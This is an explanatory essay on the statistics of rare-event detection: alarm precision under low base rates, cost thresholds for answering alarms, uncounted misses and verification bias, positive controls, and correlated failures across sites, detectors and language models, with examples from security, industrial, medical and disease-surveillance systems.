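Since 0.99998 is about 50,000 times larger than 2 × 10⁻⁵, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate, α. If the detector catches every intrusion and α is 10⁻⁵, about two-thirds of alarms are real. (The 1999 version misprints this as 0.66%.) Lowering the detection rate, d, to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. But if α is 10⁻³, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are real.

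According to studies of industrial control rooms cited by Axelsson, most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. If so, α has to be around 1 in 100,000. In the published tests Axelsson compared with this target, the anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close. Axelsson doubted that they would do as well in live use, because the ordinary traffic had probably varied too little between training and testing.

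The figure of 1 in 100,000 follows from these assumptions, though people sometimes quote it as a general standard. Events in the running example are about 100 times rarer per decision than Axelsson's intrusions, so α has to be about 100 times lower to reach the same precision.

### Do the premises hold?

The share of alarms that are real depends on what counts as one decision. The intrusive share is 2 × 10⁻⁵ whether the unit is a single record (20 in a million) or a ten-record "event" (two in 100,000), but the officer's workload differs. Suppose a detector judges each record separately, with α at 10⁻⁵. On an average day it wrongly flags ten records and correctly flags up to 20, so up to two-thirds of its flags are real. But those 20 flags come from two intrusions. If the officer gets one alarm per intrusion and one per wrong flag, two alarms are real and ten are false, a precision of 17%.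 Getting back to two-thirds would take an α of 10⁻⁶ per record. Axelsson admits to having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records.

Attacks can also last much longer than ten records. Axelsson concedes that the scenario fits poorly when an intruder uses a stolen account, since the intrusion may leave traces over a long period. The detector then has many chances to catch the intruder and only has to succeed once. If it had an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten traces, it would catch the intruder 97% of the time. Engineers could then set a stricter threshold, which would lower α and raise precision. So the requirement on α still applies to slow attacks, but it is easier to meet.

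The weakest premise is the event rate, which Axelsson calls subjective. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses a rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per session, based on 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions in one day. Those counts come from a large 1998 evaluation run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The evaluation used simulated traffic and its organisers inserted the attacks, so the rate reflects their design rather than how often real attackers try.

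### What share of security alerts is real?

More recent evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. In their survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) write that the problem Axelsson described is still a main cause of alert fatigue. They cite a measurement in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

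That number is rounded from a result in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's network monitoring raised 14,429,534 alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. The researchers could tie 1,114 of these, about 0.008%, to successful attacks.

Those 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account without a password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. All 1,101 alerts came within about three and a half hours one morning. Without that morning, the share would be 13 in 14.4 million, or less than one in a million. Describing 0.01% as a share of daily alerts is therefore misleading, because the share was zero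 on nearly every day.

Yang and colleagues attribute 27% of the remaining alerts to failed attacks and 49% to benign triggers, another name for nuisance alarms. The cause of the other 24% is unknown. If failed attacks count as real events, precision was at least 27%, thousands of times higher than the headline figure. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* attributed most false positives to benign triggers.

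The 0.01% doesn't directly test Axelsson's calculation, because his two intrusions a day were attempts. The centre in Illinois had 11 successful attacks in about four years. If Axelsson had counted only successful attacks and assumed that rate, the required α would have been hundreds of times lower.

Two other studies show how much the answer depends on what one counts. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) reports about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days at two clients of a commercial security centre, or roughly one incident per 700,000 alerts. The total includes alerts from rules that the centre had suppressed for being too noisy, so its analysts saw fewer. *ADR* (2026), on a system that monitors AI agents inside a company, reports that 34% of alerts were true positives, but it counts only sessions that two automated stages had already passed to human reviewers.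 The most common real finding was exposed credentials, a fairly frequent problem. These organisations may be attacked more or less often than others, so none of the percentages is a typical precision for security alerts.

### When is a 2% alarm worth answering?

Low precision doesn't by itself make an alarm useless. Suppose that an alarm has probability p of being real. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, while responding has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false response. Responding is therefore cheaper when

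$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of a false response}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Doctors use the same rule to decide whom to treat. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating everyone with at least a 5% risk means judging an untreated disease to be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

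If an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, the odds are 1 to 49, so it is worth answering when a miss costs more than 49 times as much as a false response. For example, if sending someone to check a site costs $500 and a timely response to a real event prevents $1 million of damage, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of $20,000, compared with $490 for answering it. Answering is therefore the better choice, even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

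At the same costs, alarms from the running example's original detector aren't worth answering. With an α of 10⁻³, the odds that an alarm is real are about 1 to 5,500, and a miss costs only 2,000 times as much as a false response. Checking every alarm for a year would cost about $15.8 million and prevent $5.7 million of damage. Responding starts to pay once α falls below about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. The cost of a miss must include only the damage that a response would prevent. If help usually arrives in time to prevent only half of the damage, the limit on α also halves.

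The rule can also help in choosing a threshold. Ulvila and Gaffney applied it to a detector with five possible settings, assuming that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false response and that intrusions are as common as in the 1998 evaluation. The setting with the lowest expected cost had an α of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and a d of 72%, which implies that only 24% of alarms are real. The strictest setting, with an α of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a d of 60%, would have raised that share to 66%, but its expected cost would have been about 40% higher because it would have missed more intrusions.

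So the α with the lowest cost was 15 times higher than Axelsson's limit. The results differ because Axelsson's limit reflects how many false alarms people will tolerate, whereas Ulvila and Gaffney assume that the officer answers every alarm worth answering. On cost alone, requiring half of all alarms to be real makes sense only if a miss costs no more than a false response, and people usually install detectors where a miss costs more.

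A cheaper first check can make alarms worth answering even when very few of them are real. If an operator could rule out most false alarms by looking at a camera feed, at $50 per alarm, checking all of the original detector's alarms would cost about $1.6 million a year and could prevent up to $5.7 million of damage. This requires the operator to recognise each real event after an average of about 5,500 false alarms.

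## How many real events are missed, and what does silence show?

For a whole fleet, the earlier formula for misses becomes

$$\text{misses} = \text{sites} \times \text{event rate} \times \text{years} \times (1-d)$$

In the running example, the expected number of misses is 300 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.3 a year, or 3 in ten years. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. The fleet's operator should expect a miss about every three years, but a single site would go 1,000 years on average before its first, so the risk looks negligible to anyone working there.

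That assumes d stays at 95%, which is realistic only while α stays at 10⁻³, because a stricter threshold lowers both.

### What a stricter threshold costs

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution both on quiet data and during events, with the same spread but with means D standard deviations apart. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the quiet mean, then

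$$\alpha = 1-\Phi(z), \qquad d = \Phi(D-z)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. An α of 10⁻³ puts the threshold at 3.09, and D then has to be 4.74 for the detector to catch 95% of events. Keeping D at 4.74 and raising the threshold gives:

| α | Threshold z | Detection rate | False alarms per year | Misses per year | Precision |
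|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 95% | 31,536 | 0.3 | 0.018% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 68% | 315 | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.20 | 32% | 3.2 | 4.1 | 38% |

At an α of 10⁻⁷, the detector misses about two-thirds of events, so its precision is 38%, compared with 64% in the earlier table, which held d at 95%.

Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ removes about 19,000 false alarms for each extra miss, while lowering it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ removes only about 145. If a false response costs $500 and a miss costs $1 million, as in the earlier example, each extra miss must be offset by at least 2,000 fewer false alarms, so only the first reduction is worthwhile. The threshold with the lowest total cost in this model has an α of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which gives about 880 false alarms and 1.4 misses a year. Staff would still answer two or three alarms a day, of which about one in 190 is real.

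A better detector would have a larger D, but keeping d at 95% with an α of 10⁻⁷ would require raising D from 4.74 to 6.84. If quiet scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the threshold has to be higher and d falls more than the table shows. The model also gives every event the same chance of detection, which is far from true in practice.

### Detection rates on a simulator and a real plant

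Blakely's October 2026 study measured how much d varies between detectors and kinds of attack when α is fixed. It tested 11 detectors from four families: four classical statistical methods, two neural networks, two methods that learn which sensors normally move together, and three that try to infer which sensors influence which others. Blakely ran them on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 data channels, and on the real sodium loop, which has 143. Blakely trained each detector on undisturbed data from the process it would monitor, with the same settings for both processes and five random seeds.

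The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged, first on the simulator and then on the plant. It covers the seven kinds of attack that Blakely could apply to both, at an α of 0.1% and the second of four severity levels.

| Attack | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow oscillation | 100% → 6% | 34% → 1% | 84% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
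| Operator mimicry | 100% → 100% | 1% → 12% | 1% → 2% | 100% → 65% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% → 100% | 90% → 1% | 95% → 2% | 100% → 100% |
| Physically consistent shift | 100% → 100% | 41% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 83% → 9% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% → 100% | 79% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 7% |
| Replayed readings | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sensor drift | 100% → 100% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 17% |

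Most of these detectors did well on the simulator, but on the plant the neural networks never flagged more than 12% of disturbed samples, and even the classical methods missed almost all flow oscillation. No family of detectors caught replayed readings on either the simulator or the plant, presumably because a replay consists of real readings from an earlier, normal period.

If the fleet's six events a year were spread evenly over the plant's nine kinds of attack, and each event gave the detector one sample, the best classical results would imply a detection rate d of 78%, or 1.3 misses a year. The best neural results would imply a d of 5%, or 5.7 misses a year. Both estimates are optimistic because they use whichever detector in the family did best on each attack, which an operator can't know in advance.

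Blakely also compared how the detectors ranked on the two processes at false-positive budgets up to 5%. For a detector that scores every sample, a 5% budget would mean 144 false alarms a day. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was 0.54 at a budget of 0.1%, 0.49 at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and 0.32 at 5%. The 0.32 figure is too uncertain to rule out zero. Simulator tests may therefore help an operator choose between detectors, but they don't predict how many events the chosen one will catch.

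Some misses come from what a detector measures, regardless of its threshold. One classical method, which looks for sudden changes in the readings, rated sensors stuck at an abnormal value as less suspicious than normal data. This happened because a stuck sensor's readings change less than a healthy sensor's, which always have some noise. Another classical method, which compares levels, separated stuck sensors from normal data perfectly.

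The study can't show that simulation itself caused the gap, because the simulator and the plant are different processes. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the true α may differ from 0.1%. The attacks did not adapt to evade the detectors, and the plant was almost always in a steady state. The study also reports rates per sample rather than per attack.

Blakely also tested a basic limit alarm, which sounds when a sensor leaves its permitted range. Its median detection rate across eight kinds of attack was zero at the three lower severity levels and 11% at the highest. It raised no false alarms, so staff who judged it by the alarms they received would have seen no errors.

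### Why misses go uncounted

Staff investigate alarms, so they learn which ones were false. Hardly anyone investigates the periods without alarms, so a miss comes to light only if the event becomes obvious in some other way. If a share r of misses come to light, the detection rate will appear to be

$$\frac{d}{d+(1-d)\,r}$$

If the detector catches 32% of events and one in ten of its misses comes to light, it would appear to catch 83%. If no misses come to light, any detector that catches at least one event appears to catch all of them.

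Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises because patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive follow-up test, which may be invasive. In a lung-scan study described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

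*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

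The standard correction assumes that patients who had no biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, or about 67, would then have cancer, as would one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50. The detection rate falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction is very sensitive to chance when a study finds few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected rate would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers contrast this with a heart-disease study that had 32 known misses and a corrected rate of 65%. With 25 misses the rate would rise only to 68%, and with 40 it would fall only to 62%. The fleet in the running example would need more than a century to accumulate 32 misses, even if every one were discovered.

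Checking a random sample of quiet periods is a good way to find missed events when misses are fairly common. In the running example, though, only about one silent decision in 105 million is a miss, so an auditor who checked 1% of all silent decisions would expect to find one miss every 333 years.

Breast cancer screening has better data on misses than most fields because people also check the images that a detector has passed as normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on 12 screening sites in Germany where an AI system tagged 262,055 examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women for further tests and found 45 cancers. That is 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found in the study, but the AI may have missed more, because about 99% of the women whose images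 it tagged as normal had no further tests. Radiologists using the AI viewer could also see the tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 on those the AI left unclassified. The tagged images may simply have been easier to read, but a "normal" tag could also make radiologists less likely to notice a cancer the AI missed.

Another way to count misses is to wait for later diagnoses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) uses interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening missed them. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double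 reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The detection rates were 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

Most of that improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, about 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The fall in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, and alone would have raised the detection rate only to about 76%.

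Waiting can also overcount misses. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 of them. The other 82 cancers may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at the time of screening. Waiting also works only for events that eventually become obvious, as a fire does but a data theft may not.

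### What does a quiet year show?

Suppose staff check every alarm from one site in the running example for a year and find no event behind any of them. Before the year began, the chance of at least one event there was about 2%. After a year with no confirmed events, the chance that an event happened and the detector missed it is about 0.1%.

Most of the reassurance from a silent year comes from the rarity of events. Even with the detector unplugged all year, the chance of no events would be 98%, compared with 99.9% for a working detector that stayed silent.

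A quiet year says even less about whether the detector works. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the detector at a site has failed and can no longer recognise events. A working detector would catch 0.019 events a year on average, so it has a 98.1% chance of a year with no real alarm, while a failed one is certain to have such a year. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{failed}\mid\text{quiet}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\times e^{-0.019}} \approx 10.2\%$$

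The quiet year raised the estimated probability of failure from 10% to 10.2%. The odds of failure would rise tenfold after about 120 quiet years.

Silence across the whole fleet, by contrast, is strong evidence of failure, because a working fleet should catch 5.7 events a year. Suppose there is again a 10% prior chance of failure, this time from a faulty software update that would disable all 300 sites at once. After a year with no real alarms at any site, the chance that the fleet has failed is 97%.

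False alarms can be a sign that a detector is running. With α at 10⁻³, a site gets about two a week, so a month without any would suggest a dead sensor or a broken connection. With α at 10⁻⁷, a site averages one every 95 years. A stricter threshold therefore makes it harder to notice that a detector has stopped working.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a country wants to show that it is free from a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". If p is the chance that the disease was present beforehand and s is the chance that surveillance would have found it during the period, then

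$$P(\text{free}\mid\text{no detection}) = \frac{1-p}{1-p\,s}$$

If s is close to zero, the result is close to 1 − p, the estimate before anyone looked. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applied this formula to a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway. It started with p at 50%, although none of the three countries had ever recorded the parasite, and adjusted p each year for the chance that the parasite had newly arrived.

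Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, did the same for polio in Australia, where doctors are supposed to report children with sudden limp paralysis and send stool samples for testing. At most about 2% of polio infections cause such paralysis, so s is small. If one person in 100,000 were infected, the system would have an 8.2% chance of detecting polio in a given month. If the probability that Australia is free of polio starts at 50%, one month without a detection raises it to only 52%, but five years without one raise it to 96.9%.

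If only one person in a million were infected, the monthly chance of detection would be 0.9%, and five quiet years would raise the probability that the virus is absent to only 56.5%. Anyone who infers absence from silence therefore has to specify how large a problem the system was meant to find. Even at the higher infection level, the probability levels off at about 98%, because travellers can bring the virus back and each quiet month becomes weaker evidence about the present as time passes.

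### Positive controls

Silence is more informative when there is separate evidence that the detector would have responded to an event. A positive control provides this evidence by exposing the detector to a known or staged event. Suppose engineers stage one realistic event at the example site, where there is a 10% chance that the detector has failed. A working detector flags the event 95% of the time, and a failed one might flag it by accident, say one time in a thousand. If the detector flags the event, the chance that it has failed drops from 10% to about 0.01%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 69%.

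Polio surveillance has a built-in positive control, because other illnesses also cause sudden paralysis in children. The World Health Organization expects a polio-free country to find at least one such case a year per 100,000 children under 15. A system that isn't finding these cases would probably miss polio too.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) collects the reports for England. UKHSA's *Analysis of acute flaccid paralysis and myelitis* (2026) counts eight cases among under-15s in 2025, or 0.08 per 100,000, and suggests there may be significant under-reporting. Part of the gap may exist because UKHSA's definition leaves out cases with a non-infectious cause. But none of the ten cases UKHSA counted across all ages had the full set of stool samples that the guidance requires. The absence of polio from these reports is therefore weak evidence that there was no polio in England.

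A positive control tests only the steps it passes through. Between 2000 and 2005, Australia reported 0.98 cases per 100,000 children a year, almost exactly the target. Yet Watkins and colleagues found that only 29% of those cases had adequate stool samples, against a target of 80%. The Northern Territory had the highest reporting rate in the country but no adequate samples. Meeting both targets in every state and territory would have raised the monthly chance of detection from 8.2% to 23.8%.

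Regular testing also limits how long a failure can last. Suppose that each detector in the running example fails silently once every ten years on average. If nobody tests them, 39% of sites will have a dead detector after five years, and the fleet will miss about 2.5 events a year instead of 0.3. With monthly tests and prompt repairs, a failure lasts about two weeks on average, and the fleet still detects about 94.6% of events.

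Such tests create extra work because working detectors will fail 5% of them, or about 180 a year across 300 sites, if the staged events are as hard to detect as real ones. Easier staged events would reduce these failures, but passing them would show little more than that the detector is switched on. Measuring the detection rate takes many more staged events than checking whether a detector has stopped working. The staged events also have to cover the different kinds of real event. The best classical detectors in Blakely's study would have passed every monthly test that used a drifting sensor, but missed every replayed reading.

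## Do errors at different sites and times occur independently?

Usually they don't. Decisions close together in place or time share weather, workload and sensors, and all the sites run the same software, so one cause can produce many errors at once. The expected totals calculated earlier still hold, but the errors arrive much less evenly than independent errors would.

Suppose α is 10⁻⁵, so the fleet averages 315 false alarms a year. If errors are independent, there will be a little under one a day on average, and four or five on the busiest day of a typical year. Suppose instead that the detector produces only 15 scattered false alarms a year, but a faulty software update, on average once a year, sets off one at each of the 300 sites in a single afternoon. The average is still 315. But if faulty updates happen at random, 37% of years will have no faulty update and only about 15 false alarms,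 while 26% will have two or more faulty updates and over 600 false alarms. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about 300, compared with about 18 if errors are independent.

Statisticians call a count overdispersed if it varies more than a Poisson count with the same mean. When false alarms arrive in independent batches of m, the standard deviation of their count is √m times the Poisson value, or about 17 times for batches of 300.

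At ten minutes each, 300 alarms in an afternoon would take 50 hours to check. Staff may be able to dismiss them together, since so many simultaneous alarms probably share a cause. If real events are unrelated to updates, the chance that one occurs in a given four-hour afternoon is only about 0.3%. Dismissing a batch is more dangerous when the shared cause is something like a storm, which can disturb sensors and damage equipment at the same time.

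### Consecutive decisions

Suppose α is 10⁻³ but a wrong flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the same site. Wrong flags then come in runs of ten on average, lasting 50 minutes. The fleet still produces 31,536 wrong flags a year, but in about 3,150 runs. Software that merges each run into one alarm would therefore give staff a tenth of the alarms calculated earlier. The number of wrong flags per day also varies more, with a standard deviation of about 40 instead of nine.

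Persistent errors are more harmful when they are misses. A detector with an independent 30% chance of catching each of an intruder's ten traces would catch the intruder 97% of the time, as calculated earlier. If whatever hides the first trace also hides the other nine, that chance falls to 30%. The replayed readings that Blakely's detectors missed are close to this extreme, since more samples of the same kind would hardly have helped.

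### Differences between sites

Suppose 290 sites have an α of 10⁻⁵ and the other ten, perhaps with older sensors, have an α of 10⁻². The 290 sites produce about 305 false alarms a year and the ten produce 10,512, or 97% of the total. Cutting α tenfold at the 290 sites would remove only 274 false alarms a year.

Engineers could easily overlook this in a small trial. If they test the detector at five randomly chosen sites, there is an 84% chance that they miss all ten bad sites. They would then expect 315 false alarms a year from the fleet but get about 10,800.

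Hospitals provide good evidence that a learned detector's error rates differ between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied Epic Systems software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers collected scores from 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched the software on. For each health system, they found the threshold that would flag 60% of patients with sepsis before its onset.

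| Health system | Threshold | Patients without sepsis flagged | Precision per patient | Median scores per patient | Wrong flags per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 93 | 4% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 83 | 7% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% | 16 | 3% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 11 | 4% |

The last column counts a flag as wrong if sepsis didn't begin within four hours. By that measure Michigan is no worse than MetroHealth, although the model flagged four times the share of patients without sepsis there. Much of that difference is probably because Michigan's patients received many more scores and so had more chances of a wrong flag. The model did do worse at Michigan in the four hours before sepsis began, when 25% of scores were above the threshold, compared with 37% to 44% elsewhere.

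A single threshold would have worked poorly across these hospitals. At a threshold of 37, which caught 60% of cases at Emory, the model would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan. Some of the variation may come from the doctors, because the study identified sepsis partly from their orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. The differences remained even though all four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients.

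### Drift over time

A threshold that works well at a site can later stop working well there. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women for further tests at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women, so most of the AI's flags must have been false. The team raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

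Throughout, the area under the AI's ROC curve stayed at 0.98, the same as on the older images. The AI still ranked images by risk about as well, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. New equipment is one possible cause. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older model by the same manufacturer. The mix of women attending also changed from week to week, which affected the human readers' rates too and made drift harder to spot.

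Drift can also affect many sites at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the original version of Epic's model as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The increase was fairly consistent at large hospitals and more variable at small ones.

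The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Still, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses said there were too many, so the alerts could not warn staff of real cases during the pause.

Short periods of drift can cause most of a year's errors. If α in the running example is 10⁻⁵ for 50 weeks and 10⁻³ for two, those two weeks produce about 1,200 false alarms and the other 50 produce about 300.

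### One model at every site

On 2 September 2026, Microsoft's Defender security software began flagging ordinary Google Search links as malicious. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*, the incident lasted about seven and a half hours, during which Defender blocked the links in emails and Teams messages. Microsoft blamed "inaccurate" behaviour in its threat-detection process. The number of affected customers isn't public, but they all depended on the same classification process, so one mistake could affect them all.

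Sites that share a model can all miss the same kind of event. Suppose the 5% miss rate in the running example comes from one kind of event that the model can't recognise, which makes up 5% of all events. The expected number of misses is still 0.3 a year. But if an intruder attacks ten sites by the same method, there is a 5% chance that the model misses all ten attacks. If misses were independent, that chance would be about one in ten trillion. An intruder who knows about the weakness can exploit it every time, which makes the miss rate for those attacks 100%.

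### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when several components fail because of one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause, such as a calibration error, and a coupling factor. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to the root cause, such as common software, maintenance staff or location. Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by addressing either one.

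The most widely used model of such failures, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, which is pessimistic for causes that affect only some of them.

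Suppose a site has two detectors, either of which is enough to protect it, and engineers test both at intervals of τ. The share of time for which both are dead is approximately

$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

If each detector fails silently once every ten years and engineers test it monthly, it is dead 0.42% of the time. Two detectors that fail independently are both dead 0.0023% of the time. If 15% of failures have a common cause that disables both detectors (β = 15%), both are dead 0.064% of the time, about 28 times as often. Common causes account for nearly all of that 0.064%.

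This 15% is realistic for gas and fire detectors. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended a β of 15% for both kinds of detector, about twice the 7% in an earlier industry handbook. The recommended value is also above the 1% to 10% range that a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 allows for sensors. The share of failures with a common cause varied greatly between installations, and some installations had no such failures in certain equipment groups.

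β also depends on the cause of the failure, so no single value suits all equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that in groups of two motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants, about 1.1% of failures to start involve both pumps, compared with 3.5% when the cause is environmental.

### Two detectors with the same training data

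Fleming's model was meant for broken equipment, but it can also describe wrong decisions. If a site has two detectors with the same α and sounds an alarm only when both flag, the chance of a false alarm per decision is

$$[(1-\beta)\alpha]^2 + \beta\alpha$$

Replacing α with the miss rate gives the chance that both detectors miss an event, which matters if either one can sound the alarm. For the running example, with α at 10⁻³ and a miss rate of 5% for each detector:

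| β | False alarms per year if both must flag | Misses per year if either can sound the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.015 |
| 1% | 346 | 0.018 |
| 15% | 4,753 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 15,776 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 31,536 | 0.3 |

Each rule makes the other kind of error more common. A β of 1% makes false alarms 11 times as common as independence predicts, but misses only 18% more common. The rarer an error is, the less often two detectors would make it together by chance, so even a small shared cause can account for most of the times they do.

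Two detectors trained on the same data learn from the same wrong labels and lack examples of the same kinds of event, so β could be well above 1%. The closest evidence comes from other software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than expected. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an ambiguous specification can cause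 this, because programmers with similar training tend to misread it in the same way.

Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote achieved less than half of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls this share "redundancy effectiveness" and points out that it can be low even when the combined system is very reliable, if the individual programs are good but fail on the same inputs.

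Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared errors more directly. They tested pairs drawn from 15 language models on true and false claims, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false one. If the models' error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

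$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that are wrong on 10% and 5% of false claims would both be wrong on 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, but on 5% if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's judgements from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that choosing a checker from a different family helps little.

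That conclusion may not apply to detectors with a very low α. In their data, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, because the models were wrong often enough to coincide by chance. With α at 10⁻³, it would account for nearly all of them. In the running example, requiring both detectors to flag would leave about 11,400 false alarms a year if ρ were 0.36, and 8,200 if it were 0.26. Diversity would therefore remove over a quarter of the false alarms, but independence would leave only 32 a year. These figures are rough illustrations, since ρ could be quite different for rare errors on sensor data.

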